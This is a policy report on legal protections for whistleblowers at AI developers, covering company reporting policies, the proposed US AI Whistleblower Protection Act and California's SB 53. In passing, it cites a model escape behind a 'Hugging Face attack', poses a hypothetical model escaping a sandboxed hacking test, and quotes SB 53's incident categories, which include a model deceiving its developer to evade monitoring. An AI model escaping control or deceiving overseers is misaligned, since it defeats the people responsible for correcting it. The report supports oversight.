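Anthropic's published policy has a gap similar to the one the signatories found in the law. An employee can use it to report that the company broke its safety rules, but it is less useful to someone who thinks the rules themselves are inadequate. If Anthropic relaxed a rule, conduct that used to be a breach would no longer be one, even though it was just as dangerous as before. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) notes that the company describes three other channels for safety concerns on its website and gave the institute further details, including on protection for external reports.

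OpenAI's 2026 policy is broader. Staff can report any good-faith concern that its models could harm customers, other people or society, including emerging risks that break no rule. But OpenAI handles these "AI Safety Concerns" less formally than misconduct. When someone reports misconduct, it aims to acknowledge the report within two business days, gather documents, interview those involved, and give an update within 30 days. The Compliance team and relevant experts review safety concerns, but OpenAI explicitly distinguishes this review from a formal investigation and states no deadline for it.

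The review also covers only whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. Before the Hugging Face attack, for example, OpenAI employees emailed executives about weak monitoring. The executives had the authority to decide and had been told about the problem, so a review could have found the process sound without considering whether it was safe to continue the tests.

Employees may also find it hard to tell which procedure applies. OpenAI lists non-compliance with its Preparedness Framework, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, as an example of a safety concern, but it classifies intentional violations of its AI safety policies as misconduct. An employee who finds that somebody skipped a required test may not know, without an investigation, whether it was deliberate.

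Neither category gives employees a guaranteed route to the board. Compliance may send a safety concern to senior leaders, an internal advisory group or the board's Safety and Security Committee, but employees have no stated right to appeal if it does not. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, has described the risk of a board depending on management for information. She said, in remarks quoted by Stars and Stripes, that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, which made it "basically just impossible" to know how well they worked.

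OpenAI's policy protects people who raise concerns and allows staff to go to regulators, legislators and law enforcement without telling the company first. It does not include independent safety organisations or the press on that list, and it classes leaks to the media as misconduct, although its appendix for European staff notes that EU law sometimes protects disclosure to the public. When OpenAI (2026) announced the new policy, it cited national security and said that current and former employees still could not reveal trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects. OpenAI has therefore adopted much of the second principle but not the fourth.

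### Reporting to the company's lawyers

Under OpenAI's first policy, employees could raise concerns with the legal team, which also played a large part in handling reports. Transformer pointed out that the same team would have to defend OpenAI if an employee later took the matter to court.

A company lawyer represents the company and has a duty to protect it, possibly from the employee who reports a problem. An employee who reports a skipped test may want help getting it run, which often serves the company too, since fixing a problem early can prevent a lawsuit. The employee's and the company's interests conflict when a written record would show that executives knew about a danger, or when the employee says that a manager has retaliated. The US National Whistleblower Center also warns that company lawyers have no obligation to pass complaints to the government.

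Involving lawyers in an investigation can make retaliation harder to prove. Attorney-client privilege keeps many communications between a company and its lawyers out of court. A dismissed employee might need notes of the investigation to prove that managers knew about the report, but the company could claim that the notes are privileged. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) points out that OpenAI has not promised to avoid making such a claim.

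The 2026 policy reduces the conflict by putting Compliance in charge of the Integrity Line and the review of reports. AIWI considers this an important improvement, but OpenAI does not explain how independent Compliance is of the legal team or senior executives. Staff can also still report misconduct to Legal.

An internal promise against retaliation may be hard to enforce. According to AIWI, such policies generally create no legal rights unless they say so explicitly, and at-will employment terms usually take precedence over them. OpenAI defines retaliation broadly, including isolating someone or reducing their responsibilities, but excludes "honest feedback or performance management", which a manager who wanted to punish a whistleblower would probably claim to be doing.

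AIWI also cites research that internal whistleblowers account for more than 90 per cent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws, and suggests that reporting internally may increase the risk. The figure doesn't establish this. Most whistleblowers report inside the company first, as did three-quarters of those who had received awards from the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to its 2021 report. They would make up most of the retaliation cases even if reporting internally were no riskier than going to a regulator. AIWI's advice to consult an independent lawyer before reporting is sensible either way.

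### The campaign for published policies

In July 2025, AIWI began a public campaign for developers to publish their whistleblowing policies (AIWI, 2025). More than 35 organisations and scholars have signed its call. AIWI also wants companies to publish how many reports they receive, what happens to those reports, and how many of the people who made them later left the company.

Publishing a whistleblowing policy would let staff compare it with the law before they need to use it, and AIWI argues that publication would reveal no trade secrets. Publication has also become common in other industries. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54 per cent published statistics on whistleblowing cases. None of the six AI developers on AIWI's list had published such statistics by June 2026.

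One company sent AIWI a letter demanding that it stop its campaign, according to AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, who would not name the company because he was still trying to work with it. Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, did not answer Transformer's questions about whether they would publish their reporting policies.

Two developers have taken steps that AIWI wanted, although its influence is hard to measure. In November 2025, Anthropic had a whistleblowing policy but still kept it private, according to its entry in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025). It published its partial policy the following month. Koch praised Anthropic for acting without a scandal or direct pressure from regulators, but less than three months earlier California had passed SB 53, which requires an anonymous internal channel. AIWI sent OpenAI 13 recommendations on its 2024 policy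 and judged that the new version met eight of them at least partly. OpenAI said it had already begun the revision when the recommendations arrived.

A published policy is only the company's account of how it will behave. Koch, Turner and Scorah (2026) argue in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that under voluntary self-policing, companies share what they want and hide the rest. Figures on how employees use the policy would be a better test than the policy itself, especially if an outside auditor checked them.

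### What staff know about the channels

There is little evidence from employees themselves. AIWI's research among employees and contractors found that many insiders do not know or understand their company's reporting system, but beyond that it offers only a few individual accounts. One person said it felt uncomfortable even to ask. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences", rather than dismissal, for using an official channel. A former insider claimed that managers were automatically told when someone took the company's whistleblowing training, which would discourage people from finding out how to report.

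AIWI gives no sample size for these interviews and does not break the answers down by company. People who agree to talk to a whistleblower organisation are also probably more worried than their colleagues. The interviews show that some employees distrust the channels, but they can't show how many.

A larger survey of staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta may help. AIWI designed it with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. The questionnaire has a five-minute core and a ten-minute extension, and covers employees' concerns, what stops them from speaking up, and which channels they would use. The survey was still open in June 2026.

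Because the survey is anonymous, AIWI cannot directly check where respondents work. It plans to detect impostors through its recruitment methods, inconsistent answers and questions about details that only insiders would know. Respondents may skip any question, including the name of their employer, and AIWI says it will not rank companies. The results will therefore probably show more about what deters people across the industry than about which company's channel works best. They will also depend on how much nervous employees trust the survey. AIWI promises "no metadata collection" at the top of the page but says further down that it monitors metadata on how people complete the questionnaire.

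## United States federal law and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act

In July 2024, a month after the right-to-warn letter, OpenAI whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to investigate the company's employment, severance and confidentiality agreements. The SEC enforces laws that protect investors, and one of its rules forbids companies from obstructing people who want to report to it. The complaint concerned whether OpenAI's staff were free to report, not the safety of any model.

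### The complaint to the SEC

The whistleblowers wrote to Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, and Senator Chuck Grassley's office gave the press a copy of the letter. They alleged that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC, and that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. They also said that OpenAI made employees give up any reward they might earn as whistleblowers. They wanted the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract with a confidentiality clause and fine the company for each improper contract.

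The SEC's Rule 21F-17, adopted in 2011, forbids impeding anyone from contacting the agency's staff about a possible breach of securities law, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. A contract's wording alone can break the rule. In the first such case, in 2015, the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 over a confidentiality statement that it had witnesses sign during internal investigations, although the SEC knew of nobody whom the statement had silenced. The rule also applies to private companies. In 2023, the energy company Monolith Resources paid $225,000 because its exit agreements made staff waive whistleblower awards.

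OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy safeguarded employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit papers. The SEC investigates in confidence and does not appear to have announced any penalty against OpenAI over the agreements, so the allegations remain untested. A fine would probably have mattered little to OpenAI. Employees might have benefited more from an order requiring the company to tell all current and former employees that they could contact the SEC freely.

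### What federal law already covers

No single federal law protects all whistleblowers in private companies. Congress has tended to legislate for one industry at a time, after a scandal. Sayidali and colleagues cite the collapse of Enron, which led to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and the 2008 financial crisis, which led to the Dodd-Frank Act. Employees of AI developers can use both laws, but mainly to report that investors have been deceived. The Defend Trade Secrets Act covers reports on more subjects but gives employees only immunity from trade-secret claims.

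| Law | Whom it protects | What they may report | To whom | Main benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act, 2002 | Staff of listed companies and their contractors | Fraud against shareholders, some other frauds, and breaches of SEC rules | A supervisor, a federal agency or Congress | Return to the job, with back pay |
| Dodd-Frank Act, 2010 | People who report to the SEC, including staff of private companies | Breaches of securities law | The SEC | Return to the job, double back pay, and a possible reward |
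| Defend Trade Secrets Act, 2016 | Anyone | A suspected breach of any law | A government official or a lawyer, in confidence | Immunity from trade-secret claims |

Under Dodd-Frank, if the SEC collects more than $1 million because of a tip, it pays the whistleblower between 10 and 30 per cent, so a $20 million penalty would bring a reward of $2 million to $6 million. But in 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that Dodd-Frank's protection against retaliation covers only people who have reported to the SEC. If a company fires an employee who has complained to a manager but not yet reported to the SEC, the employee has to rely on Sarbanes-Oxley, which generally applies only to listed companies.

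Anthropic's staff therefore gained a protection when the company listed its shares in November 2026, while OpenAI's staff will have to wait until their company lists. A listing also gives employees more to report, because listed companies must publish regular accounts of their business and its risks, and a false statement in those accounts may amount to fraud. If a company falsely claimed in its annual report that it always tested dangerous models in isolation, an engineer who knew the truth could report the claim as a deception of investors, provided it was important enough to affect their decisions.

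Private companies can also mislead investors. According to National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, employees may be able to use Dodd-Frank when a company that is listed or registered with the SEC breaks securities law in marketing its technology or seeking investment. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that the SEC has settled charges against two investment advisers who overstated their use of AI. However, these laws protect a safety warning only if the company has told investors something false. Employees of a developer that promises little about safety therefore have less to report under these laws, even if its models are more dangerous.

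### An engineer with no violation to report

Suppose an engineer at an AI developer helps test a new model's hacking ability. The test environment is meant to be sealed off from the internet, but the engineer finds a way the model could get out. The test is next week, and the engineer's manager refuses to postpone it. The company hasn't lied to anyone, and no law sets how secure a test environment must be.

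The engineer cannot use Sarbanes-Oxley or Dodd-Frank unless there is a breach of the laws they cover. Trade-secret immunity also requires a suspected breach of law. An escaping model would arguably commit a computer crime, but nobody has committed one yet, and such crimes normally require intent. Sayidali and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which an employee foresees the escape that led to the Hugging Face attack and warns a government body. They conclude that it is unclear whether current law would protect the employee.

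The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 already protects federal civil servants who warn of a "substantial and specific danger", but this engineer has no such protection.

### What S. 1792 would protect

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) would extend a similar standard to people who work with AI in the private sector. Grassley introduced it on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It would bar employers from dismissing, demoting, suspending, threatening, blacklisting, harassing or otherwise discriminating against someone for making a report that the bill covers.

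The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. (The original text already included contractors, although Sayidali and colleagues say that a later version added them.) It defines an employer as anyone in commerce who pays a covered person for work, so it would apply to a small start-up, or a hospital that uses AI, as well as to a frontier developer. It also forbids discrimination in the terms of "post-employment". That might help a former employee whom a company excluded from a share sale as punishment, although the bill does not mention shares.

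Under the Act, people could report two kinds of problem. An "AI security vulnerability" is a security failure that could let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI technology, including by theft. An "AI violation" is either an AI-related breach of federal law or a failure "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

The engineer is worried that the model will get out and attack others, so the report would probably not concern a vulnerability unless the same weakness could also let a thief reach the model. If it could not, the engineer would have to rely on the danger standard.

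Courts have interpreted this standard in cases about civil servants. Teresa Chambers, who led the US Park Police, told a newspaper that a shortage of officers had made a busy parkway near Washington more dangerous, and the government dismissed her. In 2010 a federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might come and how serious it would be, and decided that her warning met the standard. The engineer's case looks at least as strong, since the test is scheduled and the model has a known way out.

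Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not required a catastrophe before an employee may speak up. They regard the federal standard as much broader than the one in California's SB 53, which they say covers only catastrophic dangers.

The bill protects anyone who "reasonably believes" that the conduct qualifies, even if they are mistaken. If another team had already closed the gap without telling the engineer, the report could still be protected, as long as a person with the same training and information could have drawn the same conclusion.

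However, the phrase "failure to appropriately respond" could weaken this protection, because a danger counts as a violation only if the company also handled it badly. If the engineer in the example had gone to the government before anybody at the company knew about the gap, the company could argue that it had not yet failed to respond. The engineer is safer because the manager had heard the warning and refused to delay. Congress could remove the doubt by protecting reports of the danger itself.

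### Who may hear the report

The bill lists the people who can receive a protected report. Most of the engineer's options are clear from the text, but a few are open to argument.

| The engineer tells | Protected? |
|---|---|
| Their manager | Yes |
| The company's head of security | Yes, if the engineer reasonably believes that person can investigate or act |
| A colleague with no power to act | No |
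| An outside member of the board | Uncertain, because the bill refers to people "working for the employer" |
| A federal regulator, the US Attorney General or a member of Congress | Yes |
| A state regulator | Probably, because the bill does not limit "regulatory or law enforcement agency" to federal ones |
| An independent evaluator | Generally no |
| A journalist | No |

An evaluator the developer hired to investigate its testing might count as someone working for the company, but an evaluator with no such role would not. An engineer who revealed confidential details to the second kind of evaluator while asking for a second opinion could therefore be fired.

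S. 1792 is stricter than the law for civil servants about who may receive a disclosure. Chambers spoke to a newspaper and still won, because the 1989 Act protects disclosures to almost anyone unless a law or an executive order requires the information to stay secret. The Senate bill takes its idea of danger from that Act but would not protect disclosures to the public, which are the last resort in the right-to-warn letter.

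If the engineer wrote to a senator and then spoke to a reporter, the company could not lawfully punish the engineer for the letter, but it could say the punishment was for the leak. OpenAI's policy already treats leaks to the media as misconduct, which would make this explanation easier to believe.

### Complaints and compensation

An employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Secretary of Labor. S. 1792 takes the procedure and burdens of proof from an aviation whistleblower law. Under that law, the employee must show that the report was a contributing factor in the punishment, even if not the only one. The employer must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same without the report. This helps employees, who can rarely see the messages in which managers discussed dismissing them.

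If the Labor Department finds reasonable cause, the aviation law allows it to order the employer to reinstate the employee while the employer contests the case. If there is no final decision within 180 days, and the employee has not caused the delay in bad faith, S. 1792 would let the employee sue in federal court and have a jury decide.

Under S. 1792, an employee would have to complain to the Labor Department before suing. The aviation law allows only 90 days for that complaint, and the bill does not replace this deadline, so it would probably apply. Legal 500 says that the bill gives whistleblowers six years to file a claim, which could mislead someone into waiting, because the six years apply to the lawsuit. The employee must also sue within three years of learning the relevant facts. An engineer dismissed on 1 March would have to complain by 30 May. After a complaint on that day, the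 engineer could not normally sue until late November, and the company might have held a share sale by then.

An employee who won would get their job back with the same seniority, double back pay with interest, compensation that includes legal costs, and any other appropriate remedy. It is uncertain whether these remedies would cover lost equity. Sayidali and colleagues warn that a court might consider shares in a private company too speculative to value, and propose one sentence naming equity clawbacks as a form of retaliation.

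That sentence could be worth more than the doubling of back pay. Suppose the engineer earns a salary of $400,000, has shares vesting at $750,000 a year, and wins after two years out of work. Double back pay on the salary alone comes to $1.6 million before interest. If the shares count as pay, it comes to $4.6 million. (These figures are invented, and they assume that the share price stays the same and that the engineer earns nothing elsewhere.)

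No contract or company policy could waive these rights, so a company could not use an exit agreement to defeat a claim under the bill. Nor could an employer require an employee to go through private arbitration before seeking relief. Unlike Rule 21F-17, however, the bill would not penalise a company merely for putting such a waiver in its contracts, and an employee who did not know the waiver was void might still obey it.

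### What happened to the bill in Congress

The Senate sent S. 1792 to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions, chaired by Bill Cassidy. Grassley chairs the Judiciary Committee, so he could not schedule a vote himself. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced a matching bill in the House. Twenty-two groups wrote to Cassidy to support the Senate bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

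In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, the bill's leading Democratic sponsor, proposed almost the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Legislators often attach other measures to the defence bill because Congress passes one every year. Sayidali and colleagues thought the amendment was the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote.

Grassley also tried in late September to pass S. 1792 by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can stop. The attempt failed, and Legal 500 described the bill as still pending on 5 November without naming an objector. Another AI bill failed by the same procedure that week. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports that Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, blocked Senator Mark Warner's Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act on 29 September, but this does not show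 that Cruz objected to Grassley's bill.

Little time remains before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, when bills that have not passed will lapse. The defence bill is the most promising route for the whistleblower amendment, but the amendment has to compete with other proposals. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push, supported by the House leaders of both parties, to add limits on chip exports to the bill.

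If the amendment fails, the sponsors can introduce it again in January. Democrats will then have majorities in both chambers, and Lau and colleagues report that their oversight plans include how AI companies disclose safety incidents. With 56 Senate seats, Democrats will normally still need at least four Republican votes to end debate. S. 1792 is better placed than most AI bills to win Republican votes. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* notes that whistleblower protection usually has support from both parties and that more than thirty senators belong to a caucus on the issue. President Trump would also have to sign the bill, unless two-thirds of each chamber voted to override a veto.

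Broader AI bills have run into more disagreement. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported in late September that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the election. The Institute for Law and AI has argued that whistleblower law is a promising place for Congress to start because it places little burden on companies and helps with many risks.

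### Rival federal texts and state law

The Great American AI Act, a broad bipartisan draft, has its own whistleblower section. Sayidali and colleagues say that it follows best practice "to an extent", but they consider S. 1792 the strongest proposal, mainly because of its danger standard. That is a fair test, because a draft without such a standard would be of little use to an engineer who has no violation to report, even if it offered generous compensation.

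The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft bill would affect whistleblowers mainly by changing what the law requires of developers. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is revising the FRONTIER Act, which she wrote with Obernolte, and may proceed without him. The changes Lau and colleagues describe include wider reporting of safety incidents, and audits for developers whose AI systems help build new models. If these became federal duties, an employee who saw a company hide an incident could report a breach of federal law. Under S. 1792, that report would count as one about an AI violation, so the employee would not have to prove that the danger was substantial and specific.

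Anthropic's leaked draft, by contrast, would have overridden state safety rules. Many state whistleblower laws protect employees who report a breach of some other law, so removing a state's safety rules could reduce the number of violations they can report, even if the whistleblower laws stay the same. To avoid this weakening of protection, a federal bill that overrides state safety rules needs either duties of its own or a danger standard like the one in S. 1792.

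| Federal text | What it would do for whistleblowers | Effect on state AI law |
|---|---|---|
| S. 1792 and the defence-bill amendment | Protect reports of AI dangers even where no law has been broken | S. 1792 contains no clause overriding it |
| Great American AI Act draft | Provide its own protections, which Sayidali and colleagues rate below S. 1792 | Depends on the final wording |
| FRONTIER Act, as Trahan is revising it | Create federal reporting duties whose breach staff could report | Would override only weaker state laws |
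| Anthropic's leaked draft | Remove some state duties whose breach staff could report | Would bar states from requiring safety plans or incident reports |

The dispute over state AI laws dates to at least 2025. According to the Institute for Law and AI, Obernolte, who sponsored the House version of the whistleblower bill, was also the driving force behind an attempt to override those laws through that year's Republican budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws and consider withholding money from states with "onerous" ones (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, replied that an executive order could not block states.

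Congress can override state AI laws, and lawmakers have offered to combine an override with stronger federal controls. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would have overridden state AI laws while imposing a duty of care on AI companies and letting the federal government block unsafe models. Employees could benefit from this combination if the federal duties were clear enough for them to recognise a breach, but they would lose if Congress replaced detailed state rules with only a vague duty.

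### Gaps and objections

Supporters of S. 1792 want Congress to strengthen it. AIWI's *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026) welcomes the bill as a replacement for a patchwork of laws written for other industries, and praises its reasonable-belief standard and its limits on arbitration. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI said on Lawfare's *A Right to Warn* podcast that he saw no giveaway to industry in the bill, and that "at most" it did not go far enough.

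The bill may not cover outside evaluators. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that people hired to test frontier models are among the best-placed witnesses to a danger. An evaluator whom a developer pays under a direct contract would probably qualify as an independent contractor. An employee of an evaluation organisation would be protected against that organisation but not against the developer, which does not pay them and so would not be their employer under the bill. The developer could respond to a damaging report by ending the organisation's access.

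Gitau and colleagues also want the bill to cover breaches of state AI law. As drafted, it would protect the engineer for reporting that a company had broken a federal rule, but it would protect a report about breaking a California safety rule only if the report also revealed a substantial and specific danger. This gap matters more while states impose most of the specific duties on frontier developers.

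S. 1792 also offers no rewards. A reward on the Dodd-Frank model would not help the engineer in the example, because it is a share of a penalty, and a company that has broken no law pays none. The National Whistleblower Center says that Congress usually provides rewards only when it passes general standards for an industry. Congress could pay for warnings about lawful dangers from a separate fund, but someone would then have to estimate the harm each warning had prevented.

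S. 1792 partly addresses the companies' usual objection, that staff might expose trade secrets, because it protects only reports made to the company, government bodies and Congress. Coons formerly chaired the Senate's subcommittee on intellectual property (Senator Coons's office, 2025), so he is unlikely to sponsor a bill that disregards intellectual property.

The bill sets no conditions on how an employee should pass on a secret. An engineer could send a member of Congress far more technical detail than necessary, and the bill would not require the member to keep it confidential. Congress could add a requirement that employees send such details through a secure channel.

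Employees who disclose company secrets also face a legal risk. S. 1792 protects only a "lawful act", and a company might argue that taking its files was unlawful. Trade-secret immunity would not clearly help the engineer, because it applies to reports of a suspected violation of law. The bill defines a poor response to a danger as an "AI violation" but does not make it illegal. The engineer would be safer describing the gap in the test environment than attaching the company's code.

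Companies could also object that the standard is vague, since a manager has to decide whether to go ahead with a test before any court has said what an appropriate response to the danger is. Under S. 1792, however, the manager could go ahead, because the bill would penalise the company only for punishing the person who complained.

Employees who expect to be fired might also file weak safety reports, because the burden of proof would make firing them expensive. Under the aviation law, an employer can recover at most $1,000 in legal fees when a complaint is frivolous or in bad faith. But the employee must still have reasonably believed the report, and a company with good records of the employee's poor performance from before the report should be able to defend itself.

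The engineer may face a harder problem after the report arrives. S. 1792 does not create an office to receive warnings about AI, require anyone to investigate them, or set a deadline for an answer. Gitau and colleagues include reporting channels among the parts of the bill they would amend. With the test a week away, a protected letter to a senator's office would help only if someone there understood it and could persuade the company to wait.

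## California's SB 53 and other state laws

California's SB 53 already gives some employees part of the protection that S. 1792 would give them nationally. Since 1 January 2026, it has protected certain staff of frontier developers who report a catastrophic danger, even when nobody has broken a law. The same staff may also report breaches of the safety rules that SB 53 sets for developers. *How California's New AI Law Protects Whistleblowers* (Booth, 2025) describes the protections as a response to concerns raised by employees of companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

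### Which staff and which dangers

SB 53 applies to any developer that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Some duties apply only to "large" developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

The whistleblower section protects only a "covered employee". The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines this as an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

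- someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, and this leads to death, injury or loss of property
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and somebody dies or is injured
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour

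A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe, but doesn't have to prove, either that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the Act's safety rules.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escape the control of its developer or user.

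The threshold applies to the harm from a single incident, not the average harm. Suppose a risk assessor thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that somebody will use a new model to make a weapon that kills 1,000 people. The expected number of deaths is 20, but the risk can still qualify because the incident would kill more than 50. The Act gives no minimum probability, so it is unclear whether 2 per cent is high enough to be "material". If a model committed a thousand unrelated frauds costing $5 million each, the total damage would be $5 billion, but none of the frauds would qualify.

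This test is hard to meet for warnings like the one OpenAI employees gave about weak monitoring before the attack on Hugging Face. To rely on the danger standard, they would have needed reasonable grounds to fear a catastrophe on this scale, not just a break-in at another company.

Under SB 53, an employee who reports a breach of the law's safety rules does not also have to show a catastrophic danger. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, comply with it, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its frontier models, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. An employee who knows that a large developer skipped a test its framework promised can therefore report a breach of law without showing that the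 test would have found anything. The law thus turns some commitments that outsiders cannot check into legal duties, though a vaguer framework leaves staff with fewer breaches to report.

People who work on federal projects may have less protection. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a developer.

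### Who may receive a report

Covered employees may report to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. They may also use the state's existing whistleblower hotline. The list of recipients does not include journalists, independent evaluators, or the Office of Emergency Services, even though developers must report incidents to that office and members of the public may.

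A developer may not use a contract or policy to prevent these reports. If OpenAI's old exit agreement had stopped a risk assessor from contacting the Attorney General, it would have broken this rule. But SB 53 doesn't give anyone a right to criticise a company in public. It also doesn't mention former employees, so someone who has left may not be able to rely on it.

Large developers must give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. Each month, the company must update the person who made a report on the investigation and any action taken in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone accused in a report. OpenAI's published policy doesn't guarantee that a safety concern will reach the board, so the quarterly requirement is an improvement for covered employees, though the process is too slow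 for an engineer worried about a test next week.

Employees need only a good-faith belief to use the channel, but the law protects them from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause. An employee with a sincere but far-fetched theory could therefore file a report and still lose in court if the company identified and dismissed them.

Every frontier developer must tell covered employees about their rights. It can either display a notice in the workplace and give an equivalent one to new and remote staff, or send each covered employee a written notice every year and have them acknowledge it. The yearly notice also gives an employee evidence that the company considers them covered.

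### What a dismissed employee can win

The burden of proof is almost the same as in S. 1792. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the developer must justify the punishment by clear and convincing evidence.

A court can also issue a temporary order before the case is over if there is reasonable cause to believe that the developer broke the law. In deciding, it must consider whether other covered employees would otherwise be afraid to use their rights. The order stays in force while the company appeals. For staff paid in shares, such an order may be the most valuable remedy. If an employee's shares vest at $750,000 a year, an order that keeps the employee in the job through a two-year case could preserve $1.5 million, provided the shares keep vesting.

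SB 53 is less clear about what an employee who wins would receive. Its whistleblower section lets a court award legal fees but doesn't mention back pay or damages. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), written for employers, says that covered employees may pursue damages for any harm suffered. Luskin's *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (2025) welcomes the notices and the secure channel but criticises the remedies as unclear. SB 53 preserves remedies under other state laws, so a dismissed employee would be wise to sue under several laws at once.

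The ban on retaliation is also awkwardly worded. Read literally, it forbids a "rule, regulation, policy, or contract" that prevents employees from reporting or retaliates against them for it. A company that fired someone for reporting, but not under any policy, might argue that it had complied. A court would probably reject this argument, because other parts of the section refer to actions against an employee and to claims of retaliation, and courts must interpret the Act liberally.

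### Four people at a frontier developer

Staff who are not covered employees can still report a breach of law under section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, California's general whistleblower statute. According to the official summary in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), they need reasonable cause to believe that their information reveals a breach. They don't need to work in safety, and the breach doesn't have to threaten a catastrophe.

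SB 53 expressly preserves these rights, including for employees outside its own whistleblower section who report a breach of its new safety rules. The law helps those employees by creating new violations for them to report. The table applies both laws to four people who work in California.

| Person | Reports a catastrophic danger that breaks no law | Reports a breach of SB 53's safety rules |
|---|---|---|
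| Risk assessor who tells a manager or the Attorney General | Protected by SB 53 | Protected by SB 53 and section 1102.5 |
| Infrastructure engineer who finds a safety failure by chance and tells the same people | Protected only if the engineer's job includes managing such risks | Protected by section 1102.5, and perhaps by SB 53 |
| Contractor who tells the same people | Protected only if a court treats the contractor as a covered employee | Protected only if a court treats the contractor as an employee |
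| Researcher who tells an outside evaluator | Not protected | Generally not protected |

The risk assessor has the strongest case. If tests suggest that a new model gives expert help with a biological weapon and the company plans to release it anyway, the assessor can warn the Attorney General without identifying a broken rule. But if the worst plausible incident would kill 40 people and injure nobody else, the danger falls below the threshold, and the assessor would need to find a breach of law to report.

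Suppose the infrastructure engineer discovers that a server holding an unreleased model's weights is open to the internet. A large developer's framework must describe how the company secures such weights. If the open server breaks a commitment in the framework, the engineer can report a violation under section 1102.5. If it breaks neither a commitment nor another law, the engineer must qualify as a covered employee and have reasonable cause to fear a catastrophe.

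The company could argue that the engineer's job is to keep servers running. The engineer could reply that securing the weights is part of managing the risk of theft, which the Act lists as an incident. SB 53 doesn't specify whether safety must be an employee's main duty, or whether someone becomes "responsible" for addressing a risk by discovering it.

Contractors are in a weaker position than employees. *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026) says that California's law protects "employees or contractors", but the enacted definition mentions only employees. An earlier version covered contractors, and a court may conclude that legislators removed them on purpose. But Greenberg Traurig notes that California defines "employee" broadly and can hold two companies jointly responsible as employers. An agency worker who does risk assessments under the developer's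 daily direction may therefore have a reasonable claim, though an independent consultant who works for many clients probably does not.

SB 53 doesn't protect a researcher who warns an outside evaluator, even if the researcher is a covered employee and the warning is correct. The evaluator is neither a public authority nor someone with authority over the researcher. Hiring the evaluator to test the model wouldn't make them a "covered employee" who can investigate. The researcher might have a case if the evaluator worked for a federal agency, because SB 53 doesn't define "a federal authority".

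If the researcher also told the Attorney General, the law would protect that report but not the conversation with the evaluator. The company could say it punished the researcher only for the conversation, but it would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence. When OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in 2026, its stated reason was also that they had shared confidential information.

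### How the bill became narrower

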